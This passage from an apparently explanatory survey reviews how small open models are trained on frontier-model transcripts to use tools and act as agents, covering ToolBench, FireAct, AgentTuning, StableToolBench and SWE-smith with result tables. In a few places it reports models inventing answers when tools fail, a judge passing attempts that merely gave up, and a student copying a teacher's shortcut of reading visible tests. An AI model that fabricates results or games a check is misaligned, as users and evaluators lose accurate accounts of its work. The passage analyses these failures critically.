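The researchers then showed ChatGPT the documentation for a few APIs and had it write requests that would need them. For requests involving several tools, they chose tools from the same category or collection, since random combinations rarely suit a single request. The results could still be contrived. One sample request in the researchers' prompt was for cat facts and basketball news to help name a kitten after Kobe, and for a hotel for the party.

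This produced nearly 200,000 tasks. ChatGPT attempted them with the live APIs, and the researchers kept the 126,486 successful solutions, about 64% of the total, and called the dataset ToolBench. Each step of a solution contains a thought, an API name and parameters, followed by the API's real response. Here is an invented example for the request "I'm flying to Lisbon tomorrow with 200 dollars. Will it rain, and how many euros will I get?"

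| Thought | API name | Parameters | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| I need tomorrow's forecast for Lisbon. | get_forecast | city: Lisbon | Error: city_id required |
| The forecast needs a city number, so I'll look it up. | find_city | name: Lisbon | city_id: 418 |
| Now I can request the forecast. | get_forecast | city_id: 418 | Chance of rain: 80% |
| I still have to convert the money. | convert_currency | from: USD, to: EUR, amount: 200 | 172.00 |
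| I have both answers. | Finish with Final Answer | Rain is likely, and you will get about 172 euros. | |

The student learns to write everything except the responses. The last row uses one of two special functions the researchers added. The other, "Finish by Giving Up", is for attempts that reach a dead end.

ToolLLaMA started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. Because API responses can be long, the researchers doubled the model's context window to 8,192 tokens and shortened any response over 1,024 tokens. They trained the model for two passes over the data. FireAct and AgentTuning, both from later in 2023, used far smaller sets of GPT-4 transcripts.

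### One path or a search

The researchers ran each model in two ways. The simpler one is ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the response and repeats until it finishes. It follows a single path, so if it misreads a response, every later step builds on that mistake.

The alternative is a depth-first search, which lets the model backtrack. Suppose the Lisbon forecast service is offline. With ReAct, the model might repeat the same failing call until it runs out of attempts. With the search, it can call "Finish by Giving Up", which abandons that branch but not the task. The software then returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it tried there and prompts it for a different action, such as calling another weather service. The search stops at the first path that reaches an answer. If the model never gives up on a branch,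 the search is identical to ReAct.

The search makes more calls than a single ReAct attempt, so some of its advantage could come from extra attempts. To check this, Qin and colleagues let ChatGPT repeat ReAct from the beginning until it had cost as much as the search. One ReAct attempt passed 35.3% of tasks, repeated attempts passed 44.5%, and the search passed 63.8%, so backing up helped more than starting again. The researchers also used the search to produce the training data, so ToolLLaMA learned from solutions that ChatGPT often could not have found in one attempt.

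### ToolLLaMA's scores and the search

The main test had 1,100 tasks. ChatGPT also acted as the judge and decided whether each attempt passed:

| Model | ReAct | Search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% | 13.9 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% | 37.7 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% | 24.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% | 26.6 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% | 15.8 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 0 |

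Vicuna and Alpaca, two chat models from spring 2023, completed none of the tasks. Alpaca is the same size as ToolLLaMA, so the difference in their scores came from the training data and possibly ToolLLaMA's newer base model. The researchers did not report a score for Llama 2 before this training. If it would also have scored 0, the training closed 72% of the gap to ChatGPT when both models used ReAct and 103% when both used the search.

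The claim of parity therefore depends on the search. On a single path, ToolLLaMA was 11 points behind its teacher. The search helped both models, but ToolLLaMA much more. That would be expected if ToolLLaMA's early mistakes compound, because the search lets it back up and try another path. But the comparison at equal compute covered only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many extra calls ToolLLaMA needed to catch up.

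A second measure was less favourable to ToolLLaMA. The judge compared each model's solutions with those ChatGPT had produced using ReAct, and chose the better one. With the search, ToolLLaMA won 60.0% of its comparisons and ChatGPT won 64.3% of its own, counting each tie as half a win.

### What the judge counted as a pass

The rules for passing explain part of the search's large effect, because they favour a method that tries more tools before it stops. A model could pass without completing the task if it tried all the available APIs, found nothing useful and gave up, or if it honestly refused a task the judge thought was impossible. The rules for comparing two solutions also counted trying more APIs in a solution's favour. The rules for passing are still reasonable for a test with unreliable tools, since a model should not invent an answer when every service is down.

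Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, looked at where the passes came from. In February 2024 they ran ChatGPT three times with each method on the same 200 tasks, with the original judge. The averages were:

| | One path | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged impossible | 31 | 60 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 18 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 34% | 51% |

The search raised the pass rate by 17 percentage points but produced only about one more solved task. Almost all of the gain came from tasks that the judge called impossible, which passed automatically. Both methods were given the same tasks, so the number of impossible ones should have been the same. Many of the APIs had stopped working by then, so these runs exaggerate how large the problem was in 2023.

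The two groups also disagree about the judge's accuracy. Qin and colleagues reported that it agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of passes and failures. Guo and colleagues found that it was right about whether a task was possible in 65% of 100 tasks, and about whether an answer solved the task in 68% of 50 answers. These samples are small, and Guo and colleagues checked the two judgments separately, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 87.1%. Qin and colleagues also noticed that human experts often disagreed about which of two solutions was better.

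A single verdict also doesn't show why a model failed. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) criticised ToolBench for scoring only the end result, without checking whether the model chose the right tools, gave them the right inputs and called them in the right order. A model can sometimes call the wrong tool and still answer correctly from memory.

### Rerunning the test when the tools have changed

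Live services also make the test hard to repeat. When Guo and colleagues called all 16,464 APIs, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About a quarter of the calls failed because of errors in ToolBench's own copies of the documentation, not because the APIs had disappeared. In *SEAL*, Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) also found the benchmark highly unstable and reported that about 40% of its queries were labelled "unsolvable".

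These changes hurt ToolLLaMA far more than ChatGPT. On one group of tasks, ToolLLaMA's pass rate with the search fell from the published 57.0% to 34.0% in the rerun. ChatGPT's fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%, which put ToolLLaMA 19 points behind instead of slightly ahead.

Guo and colleagues then built a version that others could repeat. It stores past API responses and reuses them when a model makes the same call. If there is no stored response and the real service fails, GPT-4 Turbo reads the documentation and invents a plausible one. Human annotators had trouble telling the invented responses from real ones. The researchers kept the 765 tasks that a panel of three models judged possible, which removed the automatic passes, and replaced the judge with GPT-4 Turbo. The parity disappeared:

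| Test | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA's score as a share of ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ReAct | 29.0 | 40.2 | 72% |
| Original, search | 66.7 | 64.8 | 103% |
| StableToolBench, one path | 33.9 | 46.6 | 73% |
| StableToolBench, search | 46.6 | 63.0 | 74% |

If Llama 2 would have scored 0, the last column also gives the share of the gap closed. Three of its four figures are nearly identical, and the other is the basis for the claim of parity. The search still helps on the new test, adding 13 points for ToolLLaMA and 16 for ChatGPT, but it no longer helps ToolLLaMA more.

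The new test also has problems. With the search, GPT-4 scored 58.5, below ChatGPT, which is hard to believe because GPT-4 is the stronger model. In the human check, the new judge's verdicts were correct for only 74% of answers. So "about three quarters" is a better estimate than "equal", though still a rough one. Even so, ToolLLaMA's result is a large gain for a 7-billion-parameter model, since Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained to chat on OpenAI models' answers, scored zero.

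### Tools that were not in the training data

ToolLLaMA would be much less useful if it could only call tools it had trained on. Qin and colleagues tested this by holding back some tools from familiar categories and some entire categories. The scores on StableToolBench are the better guide here, because its judge was more accurate. For tasks that needed one tool, with the search, they were:

| Tools in the test | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA's score as a share of ChatGPT's |
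|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 44.5 | 60.3 | 74% |
| New, from a familiar category | 48.9 | 67.1 | 73% |
| New, from a new category | 49.6 | 66.2 | 75% |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools, either in absolute terms or relative to ChatGPT, which suggests it had learned to use documentation rather than just memorising particular APIs. However, every tool came from the same marketplace, and their documentation shared the same layout. During the test, the model also received a short list containing the tools it needed.

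In practice, a system has to find those tools among thousands, so the ToolLLM researchers trained a small separate model, called a retriever, to pick five APIs for each task. ToolLLaMA's original pass rate was 67.3% with the retriever's choices, slightly higher than with the listed tools. The retriever did not transfer as well as ToolLLaMA itself. Kim and colleagues found that it beat OpenAI's general-purpose alternative on three sets of RapidAPI tools but did much worse on a set of ChatGPT plugins.

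A harder test of transfer used APIBench, the dataset from a separate project, *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That project had fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to write code that loads machine-learning models from three online libraries. A typical request is for a model that transcribes speech. APIBench covers 1,645 APIs, and each task needs only one call. A program scores each answer by comparing the structure of its code with the entries in the dataset, without running the code.

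GPT-4 wrote Gorilla's training questions from documentation that already contained the correct call, so Gorilla could learn calls that GPT-4 could not have written unaided. Without documentation, Gorilla wrote the right call for 83.8% of the questions about TensorFlow Hub, one of the three libraries, compared with 18.2% for GPT-4 and 41.8% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. But the test questions covered the same APIs as the training questions, so this mostly measures how well Gorilla had learned the catalogue. Given the right page of documentation, GPT-3.5 reached 95.0% and a version of Gorilla trained with documentation reached 94.2%. Most of Gorilla's advantage over GPT-3.5 therefore came from having learned the contents of the documentation.

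ToolLLaMA had not trained on any of these APIs. Qin and colleagues gave it and two versions of Gorilla the correct documentation and reported these accuracies:

| Model | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 88.8% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | 89.3% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Gorilla, trained without documentation | 44.4% | 59.1% | 83.2% |

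ToolLLaMA came close to the specialist model, Gorilla, on Gorilla's own subject and beat the version of Gorilla that had not been trained to read documentation. That version shows how narrow training can be. In Patil and colleagues' tests on HuggingFace, it scored 71.7% from memory but only 45.6% when they showed it the correct documentation page. The Torch Hub column may be unreliable, because the Gorilla paper reports 67.2% where the ToolLLM paper reports 93.0%.

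These results are more reliable than the pass rates in one respect, since they don't depend on a model's grading. They are also much easier to achieve, because the task is close to copying when the right page is in the prompt, and there is no response to read or next step to plan.

### When a familiar tool changes

A familiar tool can be harder for a model to use than a new one if the developer has renamed it, changed its rules or withdrawn it since the model was trained, because the model may call it the way it learned in training instead of following the current documentation. Patil and colleagues showed two examples of Gorilla following edited documentation, but did not measure how often it did so.

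Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, and replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones so that a model could not answer from memory. They then trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. The other learned by reinforcement learning, using the tools itself and earning a reward for correct answers. Before training, the model got about 29% of the test tasks right. After training, the researchers changed the tools:

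| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Responses in a different format | 82% | 90% |
| Random code in place of a tool's name | 65% | 86% |
| Familiar name, but a new function | 50% | 69% |
| Error message that names a replacement tool | 57% | 89% |
| Same kinds of task in a medical setting | 59% | 88% |
| Reversed order in which tools depend on each other | 40% | 44% |

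The third, fourth and fifth rows average three tests that each changed a single tool, so many of the tasks would not have involved the change. Fixed examples prepared the model for a new response format but little else. In one case, a distance tool's error message showed that it now required "mode=3". The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new setting, while the fine-tuned model invented an explanation for the new mode and looked up a name it didn't need. When the distance tool was unavailable and had no replacement, the fine-tuned model reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres anyway.

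When an essential tool had permanently failed, the model refused to answer in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% before training. Reinforcement learning did not fix this. The model trained with it usually detected the error but often made up an answer anyway, probably because every task in its training had a solution. It also did badly when the tools' dependencies were reversed.

This study did not distill a frontier model. A program generated the sequences of calls, another model put them into natural language, and every call in the examples succeeded. The researchers also replaced their distance tool with a live one from the mapping company Amap, retrained both models and saw the same pattern. ToolLLaMA's training data covered thousands of APIs and came from live services that sometimes failed, so it should have been better prepared. Still, the same weakness could explain why its score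 fell from 57.0% to 34.0% when ToolBench's APIs stopped working, while ChatGPT's barely changed.

A fixed training set can work better if it includes problems the model may meet when calling tools. Lv and colleagues altered some of the examples so that 30% of the training set contained renamed tools, error messages followed by a corrected call, or dead ends followed by a refusal. In the test that gave a tool a new function but kept its familiar name, changing the adult-ticket price tool had halved the fine-tuned model's accuracy. After training with the altered examples, the model's accuracy fell by 4%. Its refusal rate in dead ends rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

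Each kind of example mainly taught the behavior it demonstrated. Training on dead ends alone raised the refusal rate to 99.2% but did little to help the model follow a correction. The altered examples were generated without using the specific changes in the test, but the broad types were the same. Builders of the later, larger tool datasets would therefore have to anticipate the kinds of change their models will encounter.

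## FireAct, AgentTuning and small sets of GPT-4 transcripts

ToolLLaMA learned from more than 126,000 of ChatGPT's solutions. In October 2023, FireAct and AgentTuning trained open models on far fewer transcripts from a stronger teacher, GPT-4. FireAct used 500 and AgentTuning used 1,866. Both raised Llama 2's scores sharply on the kinds of task in the training data but much less on others, which suggests that the transcripts mostly helped the models use abilities they already had.

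### 500 transcripts of web searches

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu et al., 2023) used HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model could call one tool, a Google search that returned a single short result. The researchers showed GPT-4 a few worked examples, had it answer training questions in the ReAct format, and kept 500 transcripts that ended in the right answer.

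They fine-tuned six models on these transcripts and tested them on 500 other questions, accepting only answers that exactly matched the reference. Before training, each model had worked examples in its prompt. After training, it no longer needed them:

| Model | Before | After | Share of the gap to GPT-4 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 | 63% |
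| CodeLlama-7B | 17.4 | 27.8 | 42% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20.8 | 29.0 | 39% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4, same prompting | 42.0 | | |

With 500 questions, chance can easily move a score by two points. That changes the share of the gap to GPT-4 that a model closed by about ten percentage points for Llama-2-13B and about twenty for GPT-3.5, which started much closer to GPT-4. Every model still improved by more than chance would explain. Llama-2-13B closed 63% of its gap, which is close to the 64% that Gudibande and colleagues closed on Natural Questions with 6,000 targeted examples.

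The share of the gap that each model closed also depends on how GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 scored 45.0 when it reasoned step by step without searching, slightly higher than with the search tool. Measured against 45.0, Llama-2-13B closed 55% of the gap and Llama-2-7B closed 38%. Searching probably helps small models more because they store fewer facts.

To save money, Chen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's existing ones unchanged. When they instead updated all of Llama-2-7B's weights on the same 500 transcripts, it scored 30.2, compared with 26.2 under LoRA, and closed 57% of the gap rather than 42%.

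The researchers also varied the number of transcripts from 100 to 1,000. With 100 or 200, the Llama models did not even learn the ReAct format. They reached useful scores at 500, and most improved again at 1,000. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, scored about 35 after only 100 transcripts and gained little beyond 200, presumably because it had less to learn about following a format. The Llama models also trained on each transcript 30 times, so they received more training than the size of the dataset suggests.

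### Broken tools and different questions

ToolLLaMA's score fell sharply when its tools stopped working, so it matters whether students trained on GPT-4's transcripts could cope with a faulty search engine. Chen and colleagues tested this only on GPT-3.5. In one version of the test, each search had a 50% chance of returning "None". In another, it had a 50% chance of returning an unrelated result:

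| GPT-3.5 | Working search | Half return "None" | Half return unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| With worked examples in the prompt | 31.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 500 transcripts | 39.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |

The fine-tuned model lost 5.6 and 2.0 points, about half and a quarter, respectively, of what the prompted model lost. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4's transcripts already contained useless search results and examples of how to recover from them. That fits Lv and colleagues' finding that a model handles tool failures better when its training examples contain some. The result does not show that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would handle them as well.

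Changing the style of question caused more trouble. After training on HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B took three other tests, with worked examples in its prompt both before and after:

| Test | Form of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | Short phrase | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 33.2 | 34.0 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 59.0 | 52.0 |

The student's score tripled on Bamboogle, whose questions resemble HotpotQA's. Its MMLU score barely changed, and its final StrategyQA score was little better than chance. Looking up and combining facts helps on all three tests, so a general improvement in research skills should have raised more than one of the scores.

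After training on transcripts from all three kinds of question, GPT-3.5 still scored 39.2 on HotpotQA, but it scored only 55.5 on StrategyQA, below the 61.0 it had reached with prompting alone. Adding examples in which GPT-4 had answered by reasoning without a search raised the StrategyQA score to 72.9, apparently because GPT-3.5 learned from them when a search was unnecessary.

Training on one narrow format can also damage a model's other skills. In *Agent-FLAN*, a later project on the same problem, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran further tests on the 7-billion-parameter FireAct model. It scored 9.3 on a general test of tool use, compared with 27.4 for the original Llama 2. On a test of whether a model can reply normally when a conversation doesn't call for a tool, it scored 40.4, compared with 78.7 for Llama 2.

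### How AgentTuning selected its transcripts

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to improve a model's general use of tools without this kind of damage. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, collected 35,341 instructions for six kinds of task: household chores in the text game ALFWorld, online shopping, navigating websites, looking up facts in a knowledge graph, using a Linux terminal and working with databases. GPT-4 attempted most of them, again in the ReAct format, though ChatGPT did some of the website tasks to reduce costs. For some database tasks, the researchers already had the correct query, and GPT-4 only wrote the accompanying thoughts.

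AgentTuning kept 1,866 transcripts as the dataset AgentInstruct. That is about 5% of the number of instructions, but the proportion varied widely by task. The website tasks supplied two thirds of the instructions but only 122 of the transcripts. ALFWorld supplied 336 transcripts from 954 instructions, or 35%.

The researchers selected attempts by their final reward, a score between 0 and 1 for how fully each attempt completed the task. For example, a model that bought a small blue shirt when the shopper asked for a large one might earn 0.5 for meeting part of the request. The researchers discarded every attempt with a reward below 1, except on the harder website tasks, where they accepted rewards as low as two thirds.

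Without this filter, the student would learn to buy the small shirt. To measure the effect, Zeng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the filtered transcripts and another on the unfiltered ones. They tested both on the six trained kinds of task and on six held-out ones, including science experiments, simple computer tasks and a card game. To combine such different tests, they divided each task's scores by a typical score for that task and took the average, so a result near 1 is about average for the models they compared:

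| Llama-2-7B | Trained tasks | Share of gap closed | Held-out tasks | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.19 | | 0.38 | |
| Unfiltered transcripts | 1.34 | 45% | 0.47 | 5% |
| Filtered transcripts | 1.96 | 69% | 0.65 | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 2.75 | | 2.13 | |

Filtering helped on both sets of tasks, but it keeps more examples of whatever the teacher finds easy. It also discards transcripts in which GPT-4 recovered from several errors but failed at the last step, even though a student might have learned from the recovery.

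### Why only a fifth of the training data came from transcripts

The researchers mixed the transcripts with ordinary chat. Written as a loss to reduce, their formula is

L = −η · E_agent[log p(y | x)] − (1 − η) · E_general[log p(y | x)]

As in ordinary fine-tuning, p is the probability the student assigns to the reply y given the preceding text x. Each E is an average over one dataset, and η is the weight on the transcripts, ranging from 0 (only chat) to 1 (only transcripts).

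Zeng and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, for the share of transcripts in the 7-billion-parameter model's training data, and chose 0.2. The rest was "general" chat data from ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data, so it was also distilled from OpenAI's models. About 16 of every 100 training examples were GPT-4 chats and 64 were GPT-3.5 chats.

Their comparison of each ingredient on its own shows why so low a share worked best. The last column combines tests of knowledge, arithmetic, coding and chat:

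| Model and training data | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no further training | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B, transcripts only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B, mixture | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-70B, no further training | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-70B, chat only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
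| Llama-2-70B, transcripts only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-70B, mixture | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

When trained only on transcripts, the smaller model lost most of its general skills and did worse on held-out tasks than before this training. It also did worse on the trained tasks than the model that had chat data as well. The larger model lost much less. The chat data seems to have preserved abilities the model still needed, such as understanding an unfamiliar instruction and answering in the requested format.

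The researchers picked 0.2 because it gave the best results on the held-out tasks. The scores on those tasks are therefore probably a little higher than they would be on tasks not used to make that choice.

### Trained and held-out tasks

They called the finished models AgentLM. The share of the gap to GPT-4 that each one closed was:

| Student | Trained tasks, before and after | Share closed | Held-out tasks, before and after | Share closed |
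|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.19 → 1.96 | 69% | 0.38 → 0.67 | 17% |
| 13B | 0.20 → 2.11 | 75% | 0.49 → 0.78 | 18% |
| 70B | 0.27 → 2.55 | 92% | 0.51 → 1.40 | 55% |

The averages for trained tasks combine very different results. The smallest student beat GPT-4 in shopping and in ALFWorld, where it scored 84% against GPT-4's 78%. It closed only 32% of the gap with GPT-4 on Linux tasks and 14% on websites. Six of the 50 ALFWorld test tasks were nearly identical to training tasks. In one, the model had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, while the training task was to heat the mug and put it there.

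Almost all of the two smaller students' improvement on held-out tasks came from the chat data. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.64 when trained on chat alone and 0.67 when trained on the mixture of chat and transcripts. The 13-billion-parameter model did slightly better with chat alone, scoring 0.81 against 0.78 with the mixture. Only the 70-billion-parameter model gained much from the transcripts on these tasks, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that such transfer may need a large model. The 70-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-3.5, which scored 1.49, but stayed well short of its teacher.

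Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the most impressive score, the 84% that the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM achieved in ALFWorld. *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 71% for the same model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs*, got no more than 5% from it with three styles of prompt, and 10% from a Llama 2 model they fine-tuned on AgentTuning's data using LoRA. The groups used different prompts and test set-ups, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. But the scores of a model that had robustly learned to do household tasks should not vary between 0% and 84%.

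### New ability or released ability?

The students may have improved on trained tasks because they learned new skills from GPT-4. Alternatively, Llama 2 may already have had most of the necessary skills, and needed only to learn the format and to keep going after a setback. In that case, the base model limits what a few hundred transcripts can achieve.

Zeng and colleagues favour the explanation that training released an ability the model already had. They wrote rules to sort failed attempts on three of the trained tasks by the type of the first error. Llama 2 often repeated itself or called actions that did not exist, and AgentLM did so much less often. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got an error from a function call, refused to fix it and told the user to implement the function. After training, the model wrote the correct call. The function was not hard, so the model must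 already have had the knowledge to do this.

This evidence is limited because such rules detect repetition and invalid actions well but bad plans poorly. If a model repeats one action for its whole attempt, we can't tell whether it can plan. Training on the transcripts may have only stopped the repetition, revealing an ability to plan that the model already had, or it may have also taught the model to plan.

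The results for chat data are more persuasive. Trained on ordinary conversations and no agent transcripts, the 70-billion-parameter model went from 0.27 to 0.99 on the trained tasks, closing 29% of the gap to GPT-4, even though ordinary conversations don't teach a model to query a knowledge graph. On MiniWoB++, a held-out test of simple computer tasks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.7 before training, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 19.6. The larger model surely didn't know less about these tasks, so something else was holding it back. After training it scored 60.7, and that increase accounts for more than a third of its total gain on held-out tasks.

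Agent-FLAN later examined what a student model learns from transcripts by splitting the training loss between the fixed format and the content. The loss on format soon fell to 0.04, while the loss on content was still 0.54. A quarter of the paper's 24,703 examples produced most of the improvement on HotpotQA. These results fit a student that learns the format quickly and improves its reasoning slowly, if at all.

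ATLAS trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the steps that GPT-4o marked as important, such as making a plan or correcting a mistake, which were about 30% of all steps. The model averaged 65.9 on the tasks it was trained on, against 60.5 for a model trained on every step. Most of each transcript was redundant, since a model trained on a random 30% of the steps averaged 59.9, almost as high as the one trained on all of them.

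They then let the untrained model take over just after an important step. Its success rate rose from 54.8% to 76.4% in BabyAI, a game of simple instructions, and from 18% to 44% in a maze. They concluded that the model could already handle the routine steps. Part of the rise must come from the model having less of the task left to do. If the model could not make the important decisions itself, it may have lacked only a few key moves, which training could then add, rather than the whole skill.

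Training a model without pretraining helps separate the explanations, because the model has no earlier abilities for the transcripts to release. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained tiny models from scratch on transcripts from larger open models. In a version of ALFWorld where the model has to ask about missing details, a 10-million-parameter student completed 7.5% of tasks after training on 8,020 recorded decisions and 67.2% after training on 63,379. Transcripts can therefore teach the whole skill, including the English, but only with many of them. AgentTuning's 336 ALFWorld transcripts contained only about 4,500 decisions. The tasks and model sizes differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of the difference in the amount of data needed must come from what Llama 2 had learned in pretraining.

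The same explanation applies to newer models trained on even smaller datasets. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 78 transcripts of people and an AI model working together on software and research projects. Their model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of long projects, while the open model GLM-4.5 scored 45.1%. They also report that it scored 53.7% higher than models trained on 10,000 examples, and conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity. However, "78 examples" understates the amount of data, because the transcripts averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total, and each covered many separate decisions.

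### What the students memorised

Neither explanation accounts for everything, because some of what the students learned was useful only in the exact setting where they learned it. Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, trained Llama-3-8B on the Agent-FLAN data, whose ALFWorld examples came from AgentTuning's 336 transcripts. They then changed how the game described the available actions without changing what the actions did. A model that understood the instructions should hardly have noticed:

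| Model | Original wording | Worst of five rewordings | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no transcripts | 22.4% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Trained on Agent-FLAN data | 67.2% | 1.5% | 36.9% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

On average, the model trained on the transcripts still did better than the untrained one, so some of what it had learned helped even after the rewording. But in the worst case it almost stopped working. In another game, which involved science experiments, it looked for drawers and countertops that exist only in ALFWorld. It succeeded in 1.1% of those tasks, compared with 7.8% for the untrained model.

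AgentRefine, the third model in the table, was trained on a different kind of transcript, in which the player makes mistakes and then corrects them. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent a wide variety of settings and play both the game and the player. They kept the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the student had each error in its context but wasn't trained to produce it. Including the errors in the loss reduced success in ALFWorld from 48.5% to 29.9%, in a comparison using 8,000 examples.

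This student never matched the Agent-FLAN model on the original version of ALFWorld, but it did better on all four of the other games and did not depend on particular wording. It also kept improving as the training set grew from 4,000 to 64,000 examples. A few hundred transcripts were enough for a capable base model to learn one familiar setting, but learning to adjust to new ones took far more data and variety.

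## Coding and tool-using agents trained on frontier transcripts

AgentRefine was still improving at 64,000 training examples, but its tasks were text games. Since 2025, researchers have collected transcripts on a similar or larger scale for work that people might delegate, such as repairing software or handling a request across several online services. Many of them build environments in which a program can carry out a model's actions and check the result. The same environments can be used for reinforcement learning, so recent projects often add it after training the student on transcripts.

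### Breaking software to create repair tasks

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects written mostly in Python. The model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and edits the files. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass.

Training a coding agent requires many similar tasks, which used to be slow to make. Researchers searched a project's history for fixes that came with new tests, then rebuilt the software as it was at the time of each fix. For the web framework Flask, this took an estimated 38 hours of work and produced 11 tasks.

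Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, started from working software and broke it. They used several methods to create bugs:

- A language model inserted a mistake into a function or rewrote the function from its description.
- A program made random edits, such as deleting a condition or changing an operator.
- A language model undid an improvement that the project's developers had made earlier.
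- A program combined several existing bugs into a harder one.

They then ran the project's tests and kept a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. Suppose a shop's software charges for delivery on orders under 50 euros, and a random edit changes "under" to "over". A test that expects a delivery charge on a 30-euro order would fail, and the bug would become a task. If no test covered delivery, the researchers would discard the bug. About half of the candidate bugs passed this check, and a language model wrote a realistic bug report for each task used in training.

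This method produced 267 bugs in Flask in under an hour. Across 128 projects, it produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. The researchers excluded the 12 projects in SWE-bench so that their student model could not train on the software used to test it.

### How tests select the transcripts

The main teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model. It used SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. Claude made 17,906 attempts, of up to 75 steps each, at 8,686 tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers kept only successful attempts. They limited these to three per task because too many examples of easily solved tasks made the student worse. This left 5,016 transcripts, averaging 29 actions each.

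Tests are a more reliable way to select transcripts than another model's judgment, which was used to decide whether ToolLLaMA had completed its tasks. Students trained on successful transcripts did better than students trained on a random selection. But a repair that passes the tests may still be wrong in some cases, and the model may not have found it in a sensible way. Claude could find the fault by running the failing tests, which were in the project's files while it worked, whereas SWE-bench hides the tests it uses for scoring.

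One experiment shows how a student model can learn its teacher's shortcut. When the bug report included the failing test, Claude solved more tasks but had less need to write a script that reproduced the bug. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on those transcripts tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 test runs, compared with 379 for a student trained on ordinary reports. Their scores were nearly the same, at 7.3% and 7.7%, so reproducing the bug less often did little measurable harm here.

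### Success in Python and failure elsewhere

The main student was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions:

| Test | Base | Student | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% | 58.2% | 65% |
| Nine other programming languages | 6.5% | 8.4% | 43% | 5% |

The student closed most of the gap on the kind of project it had trained on, but almost none of it in other languages. Its gain on the second test was about six tasks out of 300, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues found cases in which the student wrote code closer to Python, even after reading files that were clearly in another language.

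As with FireAct, much of the improvement came from a small amount of data. A student trained on 500 transcripts from two older teachers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 28.2%, achieving nearly two thirds of the full gain.

When the main student ended an attempt itself, its repair was right 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%. But just over half of its failures ended at the step or cost limit, often before it had changed any code. More than a quarter of its attempts contained a run of at least ten commands of the same type, often to view successive parts of a file, compared with under 4% of Claude's.

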